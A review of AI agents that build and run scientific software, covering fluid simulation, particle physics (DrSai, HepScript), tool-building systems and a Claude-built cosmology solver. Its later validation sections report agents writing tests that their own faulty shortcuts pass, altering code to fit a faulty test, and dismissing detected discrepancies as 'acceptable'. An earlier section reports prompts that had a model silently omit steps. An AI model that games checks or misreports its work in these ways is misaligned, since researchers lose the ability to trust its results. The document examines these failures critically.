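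In one task, the agent had to compare three levels of ground heating. Its files passed the automatic checks, but the reviewing model flagged that the heat flux at the ground did not match the task. The agent corrected the flux and reran all three simulations. Its final score was 85, compared with 60 for the basic agent.

Most of the improvement came from tasks about inlets and boundaries, where the average rose from 56.5 to 75.0. On full simulations of flow around buildings, the average rose only from 67.4 to 68.6. Qu and colleagues point out that inlet tasks have concrete targets, such as a known wind profile, that a program can check. The reference results also came from OpenFOAM, so agreement with them shows that the agent reproduced the intended simulation, but not that the simulation matches real wind.

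## DrSai: expert-built templates and a domain language in particle physics

An OpenFOAM agent can copy from more than 200 public tutorials, but some scientific software has hardly any public examples. Physicists at the Beijing Spectrometer III (BESIII), a detector that records collisions between electrons and positrons, mainly use two software packages. ROOT, for plots and fits, is open source and widely used. BOSS simulates collisions, reconstructs particles and makes a first selection of events. It is the experiment's own software, so very little of it appears in language models' training data.

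*Dr.Sai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system that fills in a structured description of a particle decay and the criteria for selecting it. Expert-written templates turn this description into C++, so the agent writes almost no BOSS code.

### What DrSai measures

A common task at BESIII is to measure a branching fraction, the share of a particle's decays that end in a particular set of particles. To measure how often the J/ψ particle decays into a proton and an antiproton, DrSai starts from a heavier particle, the ψ(2S), which often decays into a J/ψ and two pions. The branching fraction is

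$$\mathcal{B}=\frac{N_{\text{sig}}}{N_{\psi(2S)}\times\varepsilon\times\mathcal{B}_{\text{sub}}}$$

where $N_{\text{sig}}$ is the number of signal events found, $N_{\psi(2S)}$ is the number of ψ(2S) particles produced, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of signal events that survive detection and selection. $\mathcal{B}_{\text{sub}}$ is the chance of the other decay in the chain, here from ψ(2S) to J/ψ and two pions. A sample script in one of DrSai's prompts, for a different J/ψ decay, has 88,088 signal events, 107.7 million ψ(2S), an efficiency of 27.74% and a $\mathcal{B}_{\text{sub}}$ of 34.69%, which gives a branching fraction of about 0.85%.

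Physicists estimate $\varepsilon$ from simulated events. If an agent selects real and simulated events by different criteria, $\varepsilon$ no longer matches $N_{\text{sig}}$ and the answer is wrong, but no error message appears.

### From a card to C++

The user makes a request in plain language. A planning agent divides it into twelve steps from a fixed list, and a coding agent fills in a "card" for each of the main steps, such as selecting events or fitting a curve. The cards are in JSON, a text format for named values. A simplified card for event selection, with invented field names, might look like this:

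```json
{
  "decay": "psi(2S) -> pi+ pi- [J/psi -> p pbar]",
  "energy_GeV": 3.686,
  "positive_tracks": 2,
  "negative_tracks": 2,
  "max_abs_cos_theta": 0.93
}
```

A testing agent then runs a script that copies the values into a template. The last value excludes tracks too close to the beam, where the detector has no coverage. The template might contain the first line below, and the finished program the second:

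```cpp
if (fabs(cosTheta) > {{max_abs_cos_theta}}) continue;
if (fabs(cosTheta) > 0.93) continue;
```

In *LLM-based human-AI collaboration for HEP*, a talk on behalf of the DrSai team, Li (2026) reports that this design cuts the code the model has to generate more than tenfold. The agent can't call a BOSS function that doesn't exist, because it never chooses the functions. It can still enter a wrong value, such as 0.39 instead of 0.93, in which case the program would compile, run and discard most of the signal.

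### HepScript and the particle names

The team also developed HepScript, a domain-specific language, meaning a small formal language that can express only the operations of one field. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HepScript*, explain that they had a language model rewrite 20 published BESIII analyses as pseudo-code. They then turned steps that kept recurring, such as selecting photons, into commands. A shortened selection for the same decay could read:

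```ruby
selection.select_track {
  cos_theta 0.93     # ignore tracks close to the beam
  nChrp ">=2"        # at least two positive tracks
  nChrn ">=2"        # at least two negative tracks
}
# commands that identify protons and pions go here
selection.kinematic_fit([:pip, :pim, :prp, :prm]) {
  constrain_four_momentum
}
algorithm.apply(selection)
algorithm.execute_on([real_data, simulated_signal])
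```

The kinematic fit adjusts the measured momenta, within their errors, so that their total matches that of the colliding beams. The last line applies the same selection to real and simulated events, which prevents the mismatch in $\varepsilon$ described above.

HepScript has its own processor, which translates a script into C++ for BOSS. In DrSai, the agent also retrieves HepScript scripts for similar decays and consults them as it fills in the cards.

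Users spell particle names in many ways, such as "Jpsi", "J/psi" and "J/ψ". DrSai has a database that maps each spelling to the particle's unique number in simulation software. Without it, the system might not recognise the decay the user asked for.

Models can still invent commands when they write in a restricted language. Jiao and colleagues gave two models the text of 45 BESIII papers, a complete example script and the HepScript manual. The models' scripts produced 72 C++ packages, and a package counted as a success if it compiled and an expert judged the physics correct. On the first attempt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with 47% and GLM-4.7 with 43%. About three quarters of the failures were mistakes in using HepScript, including calls to commands that don't exist. The rest were physics errors, such as leaving out the kinematic fit. After up to three retries with error messages, both models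 reached about 95%.

### Ten requests, ten runs each

He and colleagues tested DrSai on ten measurement requests, with ten runs of each request per model. They began with five models and added three during journal review. The system could retry each step up to nine times. They sorted the failures into eight types, counting only the first failure at each step:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
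| Wrong agent | A coding step goes to the testing agent, for example |
| Missing tool call | The agent replies in prose or stops |
| Wrong tool | The agent picks an unsuitable tool or invents one |
| Unnecessary tool call | The agent calls a tool when it only needed to write an answer |
| Malformed arguments | The card lacks a required field, for example |
| Unknown variable | The agent tries to plot a quantity that isn't in the data file |
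| Unusable plan | The program can't read the planning agent's table |
| Retries exhausted | Nine corrections don't solve the problem |

Most failures involved calling tools or filling in their arguments. Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.7 succeeded at nearly every step and usually recovered from mistakes on a retry. GPT-4o usually chose the right tool but couldn't fill in a valid card. DeepSeek-R1 often failed to call a tool at all, so retries helped it little. Its trouble may come more from the tool interface than from the physics, since it wrote HepScript about as well as GLM-4.7.

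Newer models didn't always perform better. GLM-5.2 had the highest success rate and the highest cost, while DeepSeek-V4-flash sometimes failed to produce structured output, which He and colleagues attribute to excessive reasoning.

A run counted as a complete success if it produced two plots, one of the requested quantity and one of the fit. As with the OpenFOAM benchmarks, completing a run doesn't prove that the result is right. The 100 runs per model cover only ten decays, so they give limited evidence about how DrSai would handle other decays.

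A separate test checked the physics by having DrSai measure ten J/ψ branching fractions in a simulated sample of 107.7 million ψ(2S) events. Its results agreed well with the known values. The team excluded decays in which the J/ψ produces a pair of pions, because DrSai can't reliably distinguish those pions from the two produced alongside the J/ψ. Real data would be a harder test, since a simulation never matches the detector exactly.

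### What the ablations prove

He and colleagues then removed or changed parts of DrSai, using DeepSeek-V4-flash and up to nine retries:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No document retrieval | Better than the full system |
| No domain-language translation into code | 0% success at generating the analysis code, and later steps failed too |
| No particle-name database | If the first step failed, the whole task failed |
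| Prompts in Chinese instead of English | Little change |
| Several examples removed from the prompts | More hallucinations |

The retrieved documents were mainly HepScript examples, so the first row is also a test of the domain language, used as reading material. The first two rows therefore don't show that documents are useless and a domain language is essential.

He et al. suggest that retrieval mostly repeated what the model already knew, which would be surprising for software that hardly appears in training data. A more likely explanation is that the templates already contained the knowledge of BOSS, and the agent only had to fill in a few values.

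Retrieved examples can also mislead a model. Shang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *HepUKE*, had a model write HepScript for 200 analyses, with and without a similar example. They scaled the scores so that 100 was the score reached by using the correct answer to pick the best of five examples. The most relevant example raised the physics score only from 58.5 to 62.5. When an example greatly reduced the model's uncertainty, the model often copied selection values and decay modes that didn't apply. Such copying could explain why DrSai did better without retrieval, although He and colleagues didn't test for it.

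The 0% result shows that DrSai can't function without its code generator, but it doesn't show that a domain language is better than other ways of producing the code. To remove the domain language, He and colleagues disabled the functions that turn the agent's description into code. The coding agent then produced code that didn't work, and the testing agent couldn't run it.

A fair comparison would give a second agent BOSS's source code and manuals, compiler errors and the same number of retries, and let it write the C++ itself. The team has not published that test for BOSS, but some members have run a similar one for ROOT. In *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-pro write ROOT programs for 275 tasks. The grounded version received relevant source files and tutorials, which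 the system found partly through a map of how ROOT's files and classes depend on one another.

With Claude Code as the harness, grounding raised the share of programs that ran on the first attempt from 58.5% to 76.0%. After up to five repairs, 96.0% succeeded with grounding and 90.5% without. The tasks and the worked examples both came from ROOT tutorials, so some of the gain may come from their similarity. From these results, retrieval seems more useful when the agent writes the code than when a template does. A model can also write ROOT code well without templates, but unlike BOSS, ROOT is public.

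### ChemCrow's 18 tools

Before DrSai, ChemCrow also had a model choose among parts built by experts. The system, introduced by Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools. At the time, GPT-4 couldn't reliably convert a chemical name into a molecular structure, but existing software could.

ChemCrow planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts and ran them on a robotic platform at IBM by calling these tools one after another. When the platform rejected a procedure, for instance for using too little solvent, ChemCrow revised it until it passed. Another tool stopped the work if the request involved a controlled chemical.

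Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone, except on easy tasks that GPT-4 could answer from memory. When GPT-4 graded the answers, it rated its own higher, which were more fluent but often wrong. DrSai also uses a language model to judge whether each result meets the task, so a plausible but incorrect result might be accepted. Bran and colleagues warn that even a good tool is useless if the model gives it bad input, and the same applies to DrSai's cards.

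### When is it worth restricting an agent?

Restricting an agent to operations that experts have already validated reduces how much physicists have to check. In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out that when an agent writes new code, physicists have to validate that code each time. With validated operations, they only need to check that the agent used each one correctly and combined it properly with others.

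The saving grows with repetition, because BESIII physicists study hundreds of decays using much the same steps. DrSai measured ten of them without anyone writing new code by hand. Li hopes to use it to analyse all the decay channels quickly whenever new data arrive.

The main objection is that each new kind of task needs new hand-made parts. HepScript can't yet estimate systematic uncertainties, which every published measurement needs, and Jiao and colleagues excluded papers whose methods it couldn't express. The team started work on DrSai in 2023, and the roadmap in Liao's *LLM-based physics analysis assistant at BESIII* (2025) schedules automation of the whole workflow for June 2029. Liao also mentions more than 600 BESIII papers to translate into the domain language by hand, though Li has since described plans to have a model do the conversion.

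A program written in a restricted language can also omit steps without the user knowing. In the HepScript tests, the prompt told the model to skip any step the language couldn't express, without mentioning the omission, so a user could get a working program that lacked one of the paper's selection criteria. The later version in *HepUKE* has a place for free-text notes on criteria the language can't express, so a physicist can at least see what is missing.

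Agents with more freedom can already do some of this work where the data are public. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes agents that search the literature, write their own analyses and review one another's work. They used open data from three CERN experiments to make several measurements. One of these had never been made before with data from the LEP collider, and an agent limited to DrSai's templates could not have attempted it.

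Menzo and colleagues would let agents write code freely while a method is still changing and have experts turn its stable parts into fixed operations. By that standard, templates suit BESIII's routine branching-fraction measurements, especially since models have been trained on so little BOSS code. They are less suited to a new kind of analysis, because an expert would have to work out the method before writing the template.

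Jiao and colleagues hope to reduce the effort by letting an agent propose new HepScript commands when it finds a gap, with experts checking each proposal at first. Experts would then write less, but they would still have to notice when a plausible new command gets the physics wrong.

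## Agents that build tools from papers and existing software

BESIII physicists wrote DrSai's templates by hand. When a method already exists as code, a coding agent can do some of that work. Before the scientific task begins, the agent reads a paper's code or inspects a program's interface and picks out the useful functions. It wraps each one as a tool with named inputs and outputs, tests it, and saves it for later.

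As with DrSai's templates, an agent that calls a saved tool can't invent a function inside it, and doesn't have to improvise the same analysis slightly differently for each request. But saving a tool also saves its mistakes. If an agent wrapped the heated perfect crystal simulation as a tool called `melting_point`, every later agent would get a temperature that was too high, and would be less likely to notice because it would see only the number. How the agent tests a tool before saving it therefore matters a lot.

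### From a repository to a working tool

Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, describe a system called ToolMaker. The user gives it a one-sentence task, a link to a paper's code repository, and an example value for each input. ToolMaker then works through these steps:

1. Install the repository and everything it needs in a container, an isolated environment that the system can restore later.
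2. Explore the code, make a plan and write a Python function for the task.
3. Run the function on the example.
4. Ask the model whether the output looks plausible and whether the logs contain errors.
5. If something is wrong, diagnose it, rewrite the function and try again in a fresh copy of the environment.

The example doesn't include the right answer, so the fourth step can catch a crash or a strange result but can't confirm that a number is correct. The loop still solves some hard problems. In one task, ToolMaker needed nine rounds of correction to train a classifier on microscope images of tissue, during which it found that it had to extract features from the images first.

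The researchers tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks, mostly from medicine and biology. They ran each finished tool on two or three new inputs and checked the form and values of the results, the output files, and whether the tool crashed. A tool counted as correct only if it passed every check. With GPT-4o, ToolMaker built 12 correct tools. OpenHands, a general software agent given similar instructions, built 3, and nearly half of its attempts failed during installation. ToolMaker cost about six times as much per tool ($0.94 against $0.15), so part of its lead may come from trying for longer.

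One of ToolMaker's failures shows that the tools it builds can depend on the example it is given. A tool for predicting which parts of a protein touch each other worked on two of three new sequences but failed on the third, which contained a placeholder for a hidden amino acid. The example had no placeholder. When the researchers added one and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed all the tests. Someone who knows the field can help by choosing an example that includes unusual features like this.

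When given a summary of the paper, ToolMaker took an average of 18.1 actions instead of 21.8, but built 11 correct tools instead of 12. The code apparently contained most of the information ToolMaker needed.

Wölflein and colleagues used only repositories that they had managed to install themselves. In *ToolRosella*, Di, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of 122 repositories from many sciences. Their system converted 61.5% into MCP servers after three rounds of repair, while engineers with a coding assistant converted 90.2%. The system took about 7 minutes per repository and the engineers about 32. About three quarters of the first-round failures came from missing packages and similar installation problems, which at least produce error messages.

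A repository counted as converted once three of its functions returned valid output, so the success rate is weak evidence that the other functions work. ToolRosella also ranks candidate repositories mainly by popularity, and a popular repository may contain a method that specialists no longer use. Agents with the full set of tools completed 84% of a separate set of scientific tasks, but engineers had finished some of those tools by hand, and a language model did most of the judging.

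### Tutorials as an answer key

A software tutorial often includes the results that its code should produce. *Paper2Agent* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) uses those results to test tools more strictly than ToolMaker does. The system, built on Claude Code, runs each tutorial from start to finish and records the numbers and figures. It turns the steps into functions, replacing values specific to the example data with parameters. A testing agent compares each function's output with the tutorial's and fixes the function if they differ. The system drops functions that keep failing and puts the rest in an MCP server, with links to the original source code.

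However, every test comes from the tutorial's own examples, so a setting that happens to suit the example data can pass and still be wrong for other data.

The main trial used AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how a change in DNA affects gene activity. Paper2Agent built 22 tools for it in about three hours. The researchers then asked 15 questions from the tutorial and 15 about other DNA changes and tissues, and compared the answers with the results of running AlphaGenome by hand. They put the same questions to Claude Code with a copy of the repository, and to Biomni, a general biomedical agent. All three used Claude Sonnet 4:

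| Agent | Tutorial questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Paper2Agent's tools | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Code with the repository | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Biomni | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Claude Code had to write new code for every question, so this is close to a direct comparison of saved tools with newly written code. The three-question lead on new questions could be due to chance, but the total of 30 against 21 is much harder to attribute to chance. The tools were also faster than Claude Code, with a median speed-up of 3.2 times on the new questions.

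The new questions used different inputs but required the same kinds of analysis. They were probably no harder than the old ones, since the other two agents did better on them. A correct answer shows only that the agent ran AlphaGenome properly, not that AlphaGenome's prediction was right.

Miao and colleagues also built tools for Scanpy, a package for analysing gene activity in single cells, and included a stored prompt that lists the analysis steps in order. They ran the tools on three blood-cell datasets that were not in Scanpy's code, and the results matched those of researchers who followed the official tutorials. But because the agent and the researchers followed the same procedure, comparing their results couldn't reveal a default setting that was wrong for those cells.

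Even with correct tools, the agent has to interpret the results. Miao and colleagues asked the agent why a particular DNA variant correlates with LDL cholesterol. It picked *SORT1* as the most likely gene, while AlphaGenome's developers had emphasised *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*. The three genes had nearly identical scores (0.99982 for *SORT1* and 0.99998 for each of the others), and measurements from human liver linked the variant to all three. The agent also gave weight to the known role of *SORT1* in cholesterol transport. The researchers see the disagreement as a strength because it lets users re-examine published conclusions, but testing the tools can't show which gene is responsible.

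### Learning from old versions of desktop programs

Research software doesn't always come with a paper and a tutorial for each task. QGIS, for maps, and FreeCAD, for engineering design, are large desktop programs with their own scripting interfaces. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) used the release histories of such programs to study what makes an interface easier for an agent to use. They gave the same agent the same 255 tasks in four releases of six programs, and a script checked each saved file.

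The newest release beat the oldest in all 12 combinations of program and model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, success in QGIS rose from 33% to 65%. Part of the rise could come from training data, if models know recent releases better, but the records of the agents' work also point to specific changes in the programs. Wu and colleagues identify three properties that matter:

- **Discoverability.** The agent can find out which operations exist and how to use them.
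- **Granularity.** One operation achieves something a user would ask for. To colour countries by GDP in equal bands, an agent using QGIS 3.10 had to build eleven classes by hand, and it failed after 33 turns. QGIS 3.44 has an operation that needs only the width of a band, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns.
- **Observability.** The agent can read back what it has changed. This remained a problem in every release. For example, QGIS has a function that sets the angle of a fill symbol but no matching function that reads it.

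Their system, ANIS, builds an interface with these properties for a program that is already installed. It queries the running program for its operations and settings, and a model writes a command for each. ANIS runs the command, saves and reopens the file, and keeps the command only if its effect is still there. Where it can, it pairs each command that changes a setting with one that reads it. When the same series of commands recurs in at least three requests and serves a common goal, ANIS combines them into a single command and tests it on a clean file. Building each interface took 17 to 36 hours.

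Wu and colleagues added two more programs and tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 368 tasks, with three attempts at each. They compared ANIS with each program's own scripting interface and with CLI-Anything, an earlier system that generates command-line tools:

| Interface | All eight programs | QGIS | FreeCAD | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's own | 68.5% | 68.5% | 96.8% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 13.0% | 45.2% | 67,000 |
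| ANIS, single commands | 72.3% | 77.8% | 77.4% | 22,600 |
| ANIS with combined commands | 74.5% | 81.5% | 77.4% | 21,200 |

The saving in tokens is more impressive than the gain in success, although it doesn't count the resources used to build the interface. The results in the last row are also slightly inflated, because ANIS derived the combined commands from earlier solutions to the same tasks. On 110 tasks that ANIS hadn't used to derive them, the combined commands raised the number of successes from 64 to 67.

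Results on FreeCAD got worse. Wu and colleagues explain that FreeCAD operations often depend on other objects in the design, so ANIS couldn't validate some operations and left them out. This accounts for only part of the drop, since a necessary command was missing in just two of the seven failures.

When the researchers told the agent not to use the commands for reading settings, its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. One task in Blender, a 3D graphics program, was to turn a chair towards a table. The agent rotated the chair by 180° without checking its starting position and got a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair still faced the wrong way.

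ANIS tests whether a command has a lasting effect on the file, so a scientifically poor choice can still pass. For example, a command that sets a map's projection will pass even if that projection distorts the areas a geographer wants to measure.

### Giving the agents official manuals

Wu and colleagues also tested whether documentation helped agents use the programs' own scripting interfaces. They ran four models on all 368 tasks, with and without offline copies of the official manuals. They told the agents to consult the manuals when unsure.

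| Model | Without manuals | With manuals | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.9% | 72.3% | +1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.4% | 60.3% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.5% | 66.8% | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 75.5% | −1.9 |

These changes amount to between four and seven tasks out of 368, so the manuals made almost no difference overall. But with the manuals, Haiku spent 36.2% of its tokens on exploration instead of 28.8%, and Kimi spent 32.5% instead of 24.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the material was irrelevant or described another version, and that agents still overlooked important constraints.

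The results also varied by program. With manuals, all four models did slightly better on the presentation program Impress, but none improved on Blender or the word processor Writer. FreeCAD scores didn't change.

Retrieval helped far more in MatClaw's tests, but those used multiple-choice questions, and the model couldn't run code. The desktop agents already had some bundled reference material and could inspect the running program and learn from its errors, so the manuals probably had less to add. The manuals were also complete, not short guides selected and corrected by an expert, so the test doesn't show whether curated documentation would have helped.

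### Do the tools stay correct on new data?

As of December 2026, no study published that year appears to measure whether tools that agents built from scientific papers stay correct on new research data. The closest test, in *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026), uses simpler problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote tools for jobs such as decoding data formats and fitting curves, and the researchers ran 222 of the tools on five or six hidden inputs each. The tools ran without errors, but 215 scored zero. Programs that people wrote for the same jobs passed every test.

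ToolMaker and Paper2Agent would probably do much better than this. They wrap code that researchers have already used, while Haiku, a small model, wrote its tools from scratch and completed only about a third of the tasks in those sessions. Some tools may also have been written for a different form of input than the hidden tests used. Still, running without errors was no sign that a tool was correct.

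A stricter rule is to save a tool only after it has helped produce a known correct answer. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to collect 925 tools for physics, chemistry, mathematics and materials science. The rule requires problems with known answers, and a faulty tool can still pass a few tests by luck. A tool that is right for 80% of inputs will pass three independent tests about half the time, since $0.8^3\approx0.51$.

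Tests can also miss information that a wrapper leaves out. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 scientific resources in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for agents. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but the result was incomplete or misleading, and traced 25 to the wrappers. One wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, drops the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. The researchers looked for suspected faults, so these numbers aren't a failure rate, and the researchers don't say whether agents wrote the wrappers. But an agent building a wrapper could easily make the same omission, and a test of the remaining fields would pass.

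Agents that later use a tool can't be relied on to notice its faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so they may have caught some of the real faults by chance.

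### Do later agents use the tools?

Lu and colleagues measure reuse as the share of saved tools that agents have successfully used again at least $k$ times:

$$\text{TRR@}k=\frac{\text{number of tools reused at least } k \text{ times}}{\text{number of tools in the library}}$$

Agents reuse some of the tools they build, but the benefit isn't always clear. In one set of office tasks in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 created 21 tools and used 12 of them in later tasks. On tasks where it used such tools, its average score was not detectably higher than with ordinary shell commands.

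In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski and colleagues (2026) had agents write whole software libraries, then gave those libraries to other agents. The agents using the libraries often rewrote functions that were already in them, mainly because the libraries were rigid or hard to use. They also underused libraries written by people.

Both studies involved general software work, where a capable agent can quickly write a good replacement for a saved tool. Saved tools are probably worth more for specialised software such as AlphaGenome, where Claude Code got 9 of 30 answers wrong when it wrote new code each time.

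## A cosmology solver checked against a reference program

Many of the agent-built tools above ran without errors but gave wrong answers. Where a trusted program already does the same job, a stricter test is to run both programs on the same input and compare the numbers. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude built a cosmology program using this test. Within a few days, its results differed from the reference program's by less than 1%, though not in every setting.

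### What a Boltzmann solver computes

The cosmic microwave background is light from the early universe, and its temperature varies slightly across the sky. A Boltzmann solver takes a set of assumptions, such as how much dark matter there is, and predicts how strong these variations should be at each angular scale. It does this by solving linked equations for light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter. Cosmologists compare the predictions with telescope data to see which assumptions fit.

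The two standard solvers are CLASS and CAMB. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a differentiable one, which also computes how each result changes when an input changes slightly. A fitting program can use this to find the best inputs much faster. Specialist groups had already built differentiable solvers with some of CLASS's features, typically over months or years. Mishra-Sharma had only a general knowledge of the field, so the project also tested whether a non-specialist could supervise such work.

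### Rules, notes and a reference

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code. Its context file, CLAUDE.md, set the goal of reproducing all the features of CLASS in differentiable form, with the main results within 0.1% of CLASS's. CLASS and CAMB typically agree to about 0.1%, so a stricter target would have meant little. Mishra-Sharma also suggests putting working rules in this file, such as running the tests before saving each version and never saving code that breaks a previously passing test.

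The agent kept notes for later sessions in a second file, CHANGELOG.md. Mishra-Sharma recommends recording failed approaches there so that the agent doesn't try them again in later sessions. In one sample entry, a numerical method called Tsit5 failed because the equations were too stiff, and the agent switched to Kvaerno5. Stiff equations mix very fast changes with slow ones, and a simple method has to take tiny steps throughout to handle the fast ones.

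The third part was CLASS itself. The agent had its source code and was instructed to write tests based on CLASS and run them continuously.

### How close it came

Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier version of the account, mentions that the agent did not run continuously and needed several restarts. Both versions report "sub-percent agreement", which covers anything below 1%, so the account doesn't establish that the solver met its 0.1% target. Mishra-Sharma says the solver isn't ready for production use. There was no second run without CLASS, so we don't know how much the reference program contributed.

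The agent made mistakes that a cosmologist would have avoided, and spent hours on bugs that a specialist would have spotted at once. Some of these errors involved gauges, different coordinate systems for describing small ripples in space and matter. The density of a ripple depends on the gauge, although the predicted appearance of the sky doesn't. Combining a formula from one gauge with a quantity from another therefore gives a wrong answer.

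For a while the agent also tested its code with only one set of cosmological parameters, which can hide whole classes of error. If the test universe is flat, for example, its curvature is zero, so a mistake in any term multiplied by the curvature doesn't affect the result.

### Why documentation isn't enough

An agent can learn from a manual which equations belong to which gauge, but not whether its own code follows them. Error messages, which helped the OpenFOAM agents greatly, cover only the faults that a program detects. A reference program gives the expected number for a particular input, so comparing results can expose a missing factor of two even if nobody suspected it.

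A reference program also contains decisions that nobody wrote down. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, gives several examples. It is a field report on eight software projects, mostly in biology, which OpenAI published in July 2026. One team used agents to rewrite STAR, which matches fragments of RNA sequence to positions in a genome. In one place the agent wrote `>=` where STAR has `>`. The two behave differently only when the values are equal, so the mistake had almost no visible effect on the output.

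### Finding the faulty step

A small error early in a Boltzmann solver affects everything after it. Suppose the agent's code makes the density of free electrons 2% too high. (The numbers here are invented and the physics is simplified.) Before atoms formed, light scattered off free electrons and gradually diffused, which smoothed out small ripples. The diffusion length $\lambda$ follows

$$\lambda^2 \propto \int \frac{d\eta}{a\,n_e\,\sigma_T}$$

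where $n_e$ is the density of free electrons, $\sigma_T$ measures how strongly each one scatters light, $a$ is the relative size of the universe and $\eta$ is a measure of time. With 2% more electrons, $\lambda^2$ is about 2% too small.

Diffusion multiplies the strength of ripples with wavenumber $k$ by $e^{-2k^2\lambda^2}$. At a scale where the exponent should be $-2$, the agent's code gets about $-1.96$, so its result is too high by a factor of $e^{0.04}$, or about 4%.

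That 4% could come from almost anywhere in the program. Comparing intermediate quantities with CLASS narrows it down:

| Stage | Quantity compared | Difference from CLASS |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of the universe | Expansion rate | 0% |
| Formation of atoms | Free-electron density | +2% |
| Diffusion of light | Diffusion length | −1% |
| Final prediction | Strength of the variations | +4% |

The first disagreement is in the electron density, so the agent should look for the mistake there. It can then feed CLASS's electron density into its own later stages. If the 4% discrepancy disappears, those stages are correct for this input.

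In a longer program, the agent can compare the middle stage first and halve the remaining stages each time, so 16 stages need about four comparisons. Both programs must use the same gauge, or correct code will appear faulty.

Errors are harder to separate when several occur at once. If one makes a result 3% too high and another makes it 3% too low, fixing only one makes the result worse. The STAR team ran into a similar problem when the two programs agreed on about 90% of reads. Each fix broke a test, so the agent undid it and made no further progress. The team then let the agent add debugging output to STAR itself and follow single reads through both programs, and told it to accept temporary setbacks. Agreement rose to more than 99.8% on a test set of 10,000 yeast reads, excluding differences caused by random choices between equally good matches.

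### What a matching result can miss

The STAR comparison covered where each read matched and a few related fields, but not the quality scores. When the team later ran the new program in a full analysis workflow, they found that it added 33 to those scores, which doubled the reported average quality.

Agreement at some settings can also hide an error that matters at others. Another team in the report added a new sampler to bayesm, a statistics package. A sampler explores which parameter values fit the data, and this one should scale its step for each parameter by that parameter's variance. The agent's code scaled it by one divided by the variance. If two parameters both have a variance of 4, the code scales both steps by 1/4, and an automatic adjustment of the overall step size hides the mistake. If the variances are 4 and 1, the steps should be in the ratio 4:1, but the code makes them 1:4,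 and adjusting the overall step size can't change that ratio. The sampler passed on a model whose parameters had similar variances and failed on one where they differed widely.

Short tests can miss some errors. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026) describes a new version of a land-surface model in which some differences from the original appeared only after a simulated year, because the model updates certain running totals annually. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026) compares a different land model with its Fortran original over 31 days at one walnut orchard, which is too short a period to reveal an error in an annual update.

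Mishra-Sharma's agent had to match CLASS, so if CLASS contained a bug, correcting it would have counted as a failure. Comparing programs that work differently reduces this risk. *Dark matter-baryons elastic coupling* (2026) added the same new effect to CLASS, which uses an approximation for tightly coupled light and matter, and to SymBoltz, which doesn't. The results were compatible, so the approximation was probably good enough. But both programs used the same equations for the new effect, so the comparison would not have revealed a mistake in them.

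### Who checks the checks?

Agents can write tests as well as code, but Li and colleagues' report gives reasons not to rely on those tests alone. In a data-compression project, the agent wrote incorrect shortcuts along with plausible tests that the shortcuts passed. The developer found the errors by reading the code. In a project on synthetic genomes, a faulty test reported a problem that didn't exist, and the agent changed the program instead of the test.

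Agents may also detect a discrepancy but dismiss it. Ewels, who combined 15 quality-control tools for RNA data into one program, found that the agent had usually detected small numerical differences but called them "acceptable". The first version took days, and matching the original outputs took another month. If people set a tolerance in advance, like the 0.1% target for the cosmology solver, they can more easily reject such claims.

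In seven of the eight projects, people designed the checks and judged the results. In the eighth, which sped up a program that simulates DNA reads, the agent built its own checks, but there was little room for judgement because the new output had to match the old byte for byte. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), concludes that validation is now the bottleneck. The evidence comes from a small, selected group of projects whose teams reported their own results, and Li and colleagues did not reproduce all of them.

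### When no reference program exists

New research often has no trusted program to match. Matsen, a computational biologist, suggests making a small one. In Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents*, Matsen advises writing the calculation first in a slow but obviously correct way, then using it to test the fast version. The two invented functions below count pairs of points closer together than `r`:

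```python
def count_slow(x, r):
    n = 0
    for i in range(len(x)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(x)):
            if abs(x[i] - x[j]) < r:
                n += 1
    return n

def count_fast(x, r):
    close = np.abs(x[:, None] - x[None, :]) < r
    return close.sum() // 2
```

For points at 0, 1 and 5 with `r = 2`, the slow function returns 1 and the fast one returns 2. The fast function also counts each point as a match with itself. Its answer looks reasonable, so the error would be easy to miss without the slow version.

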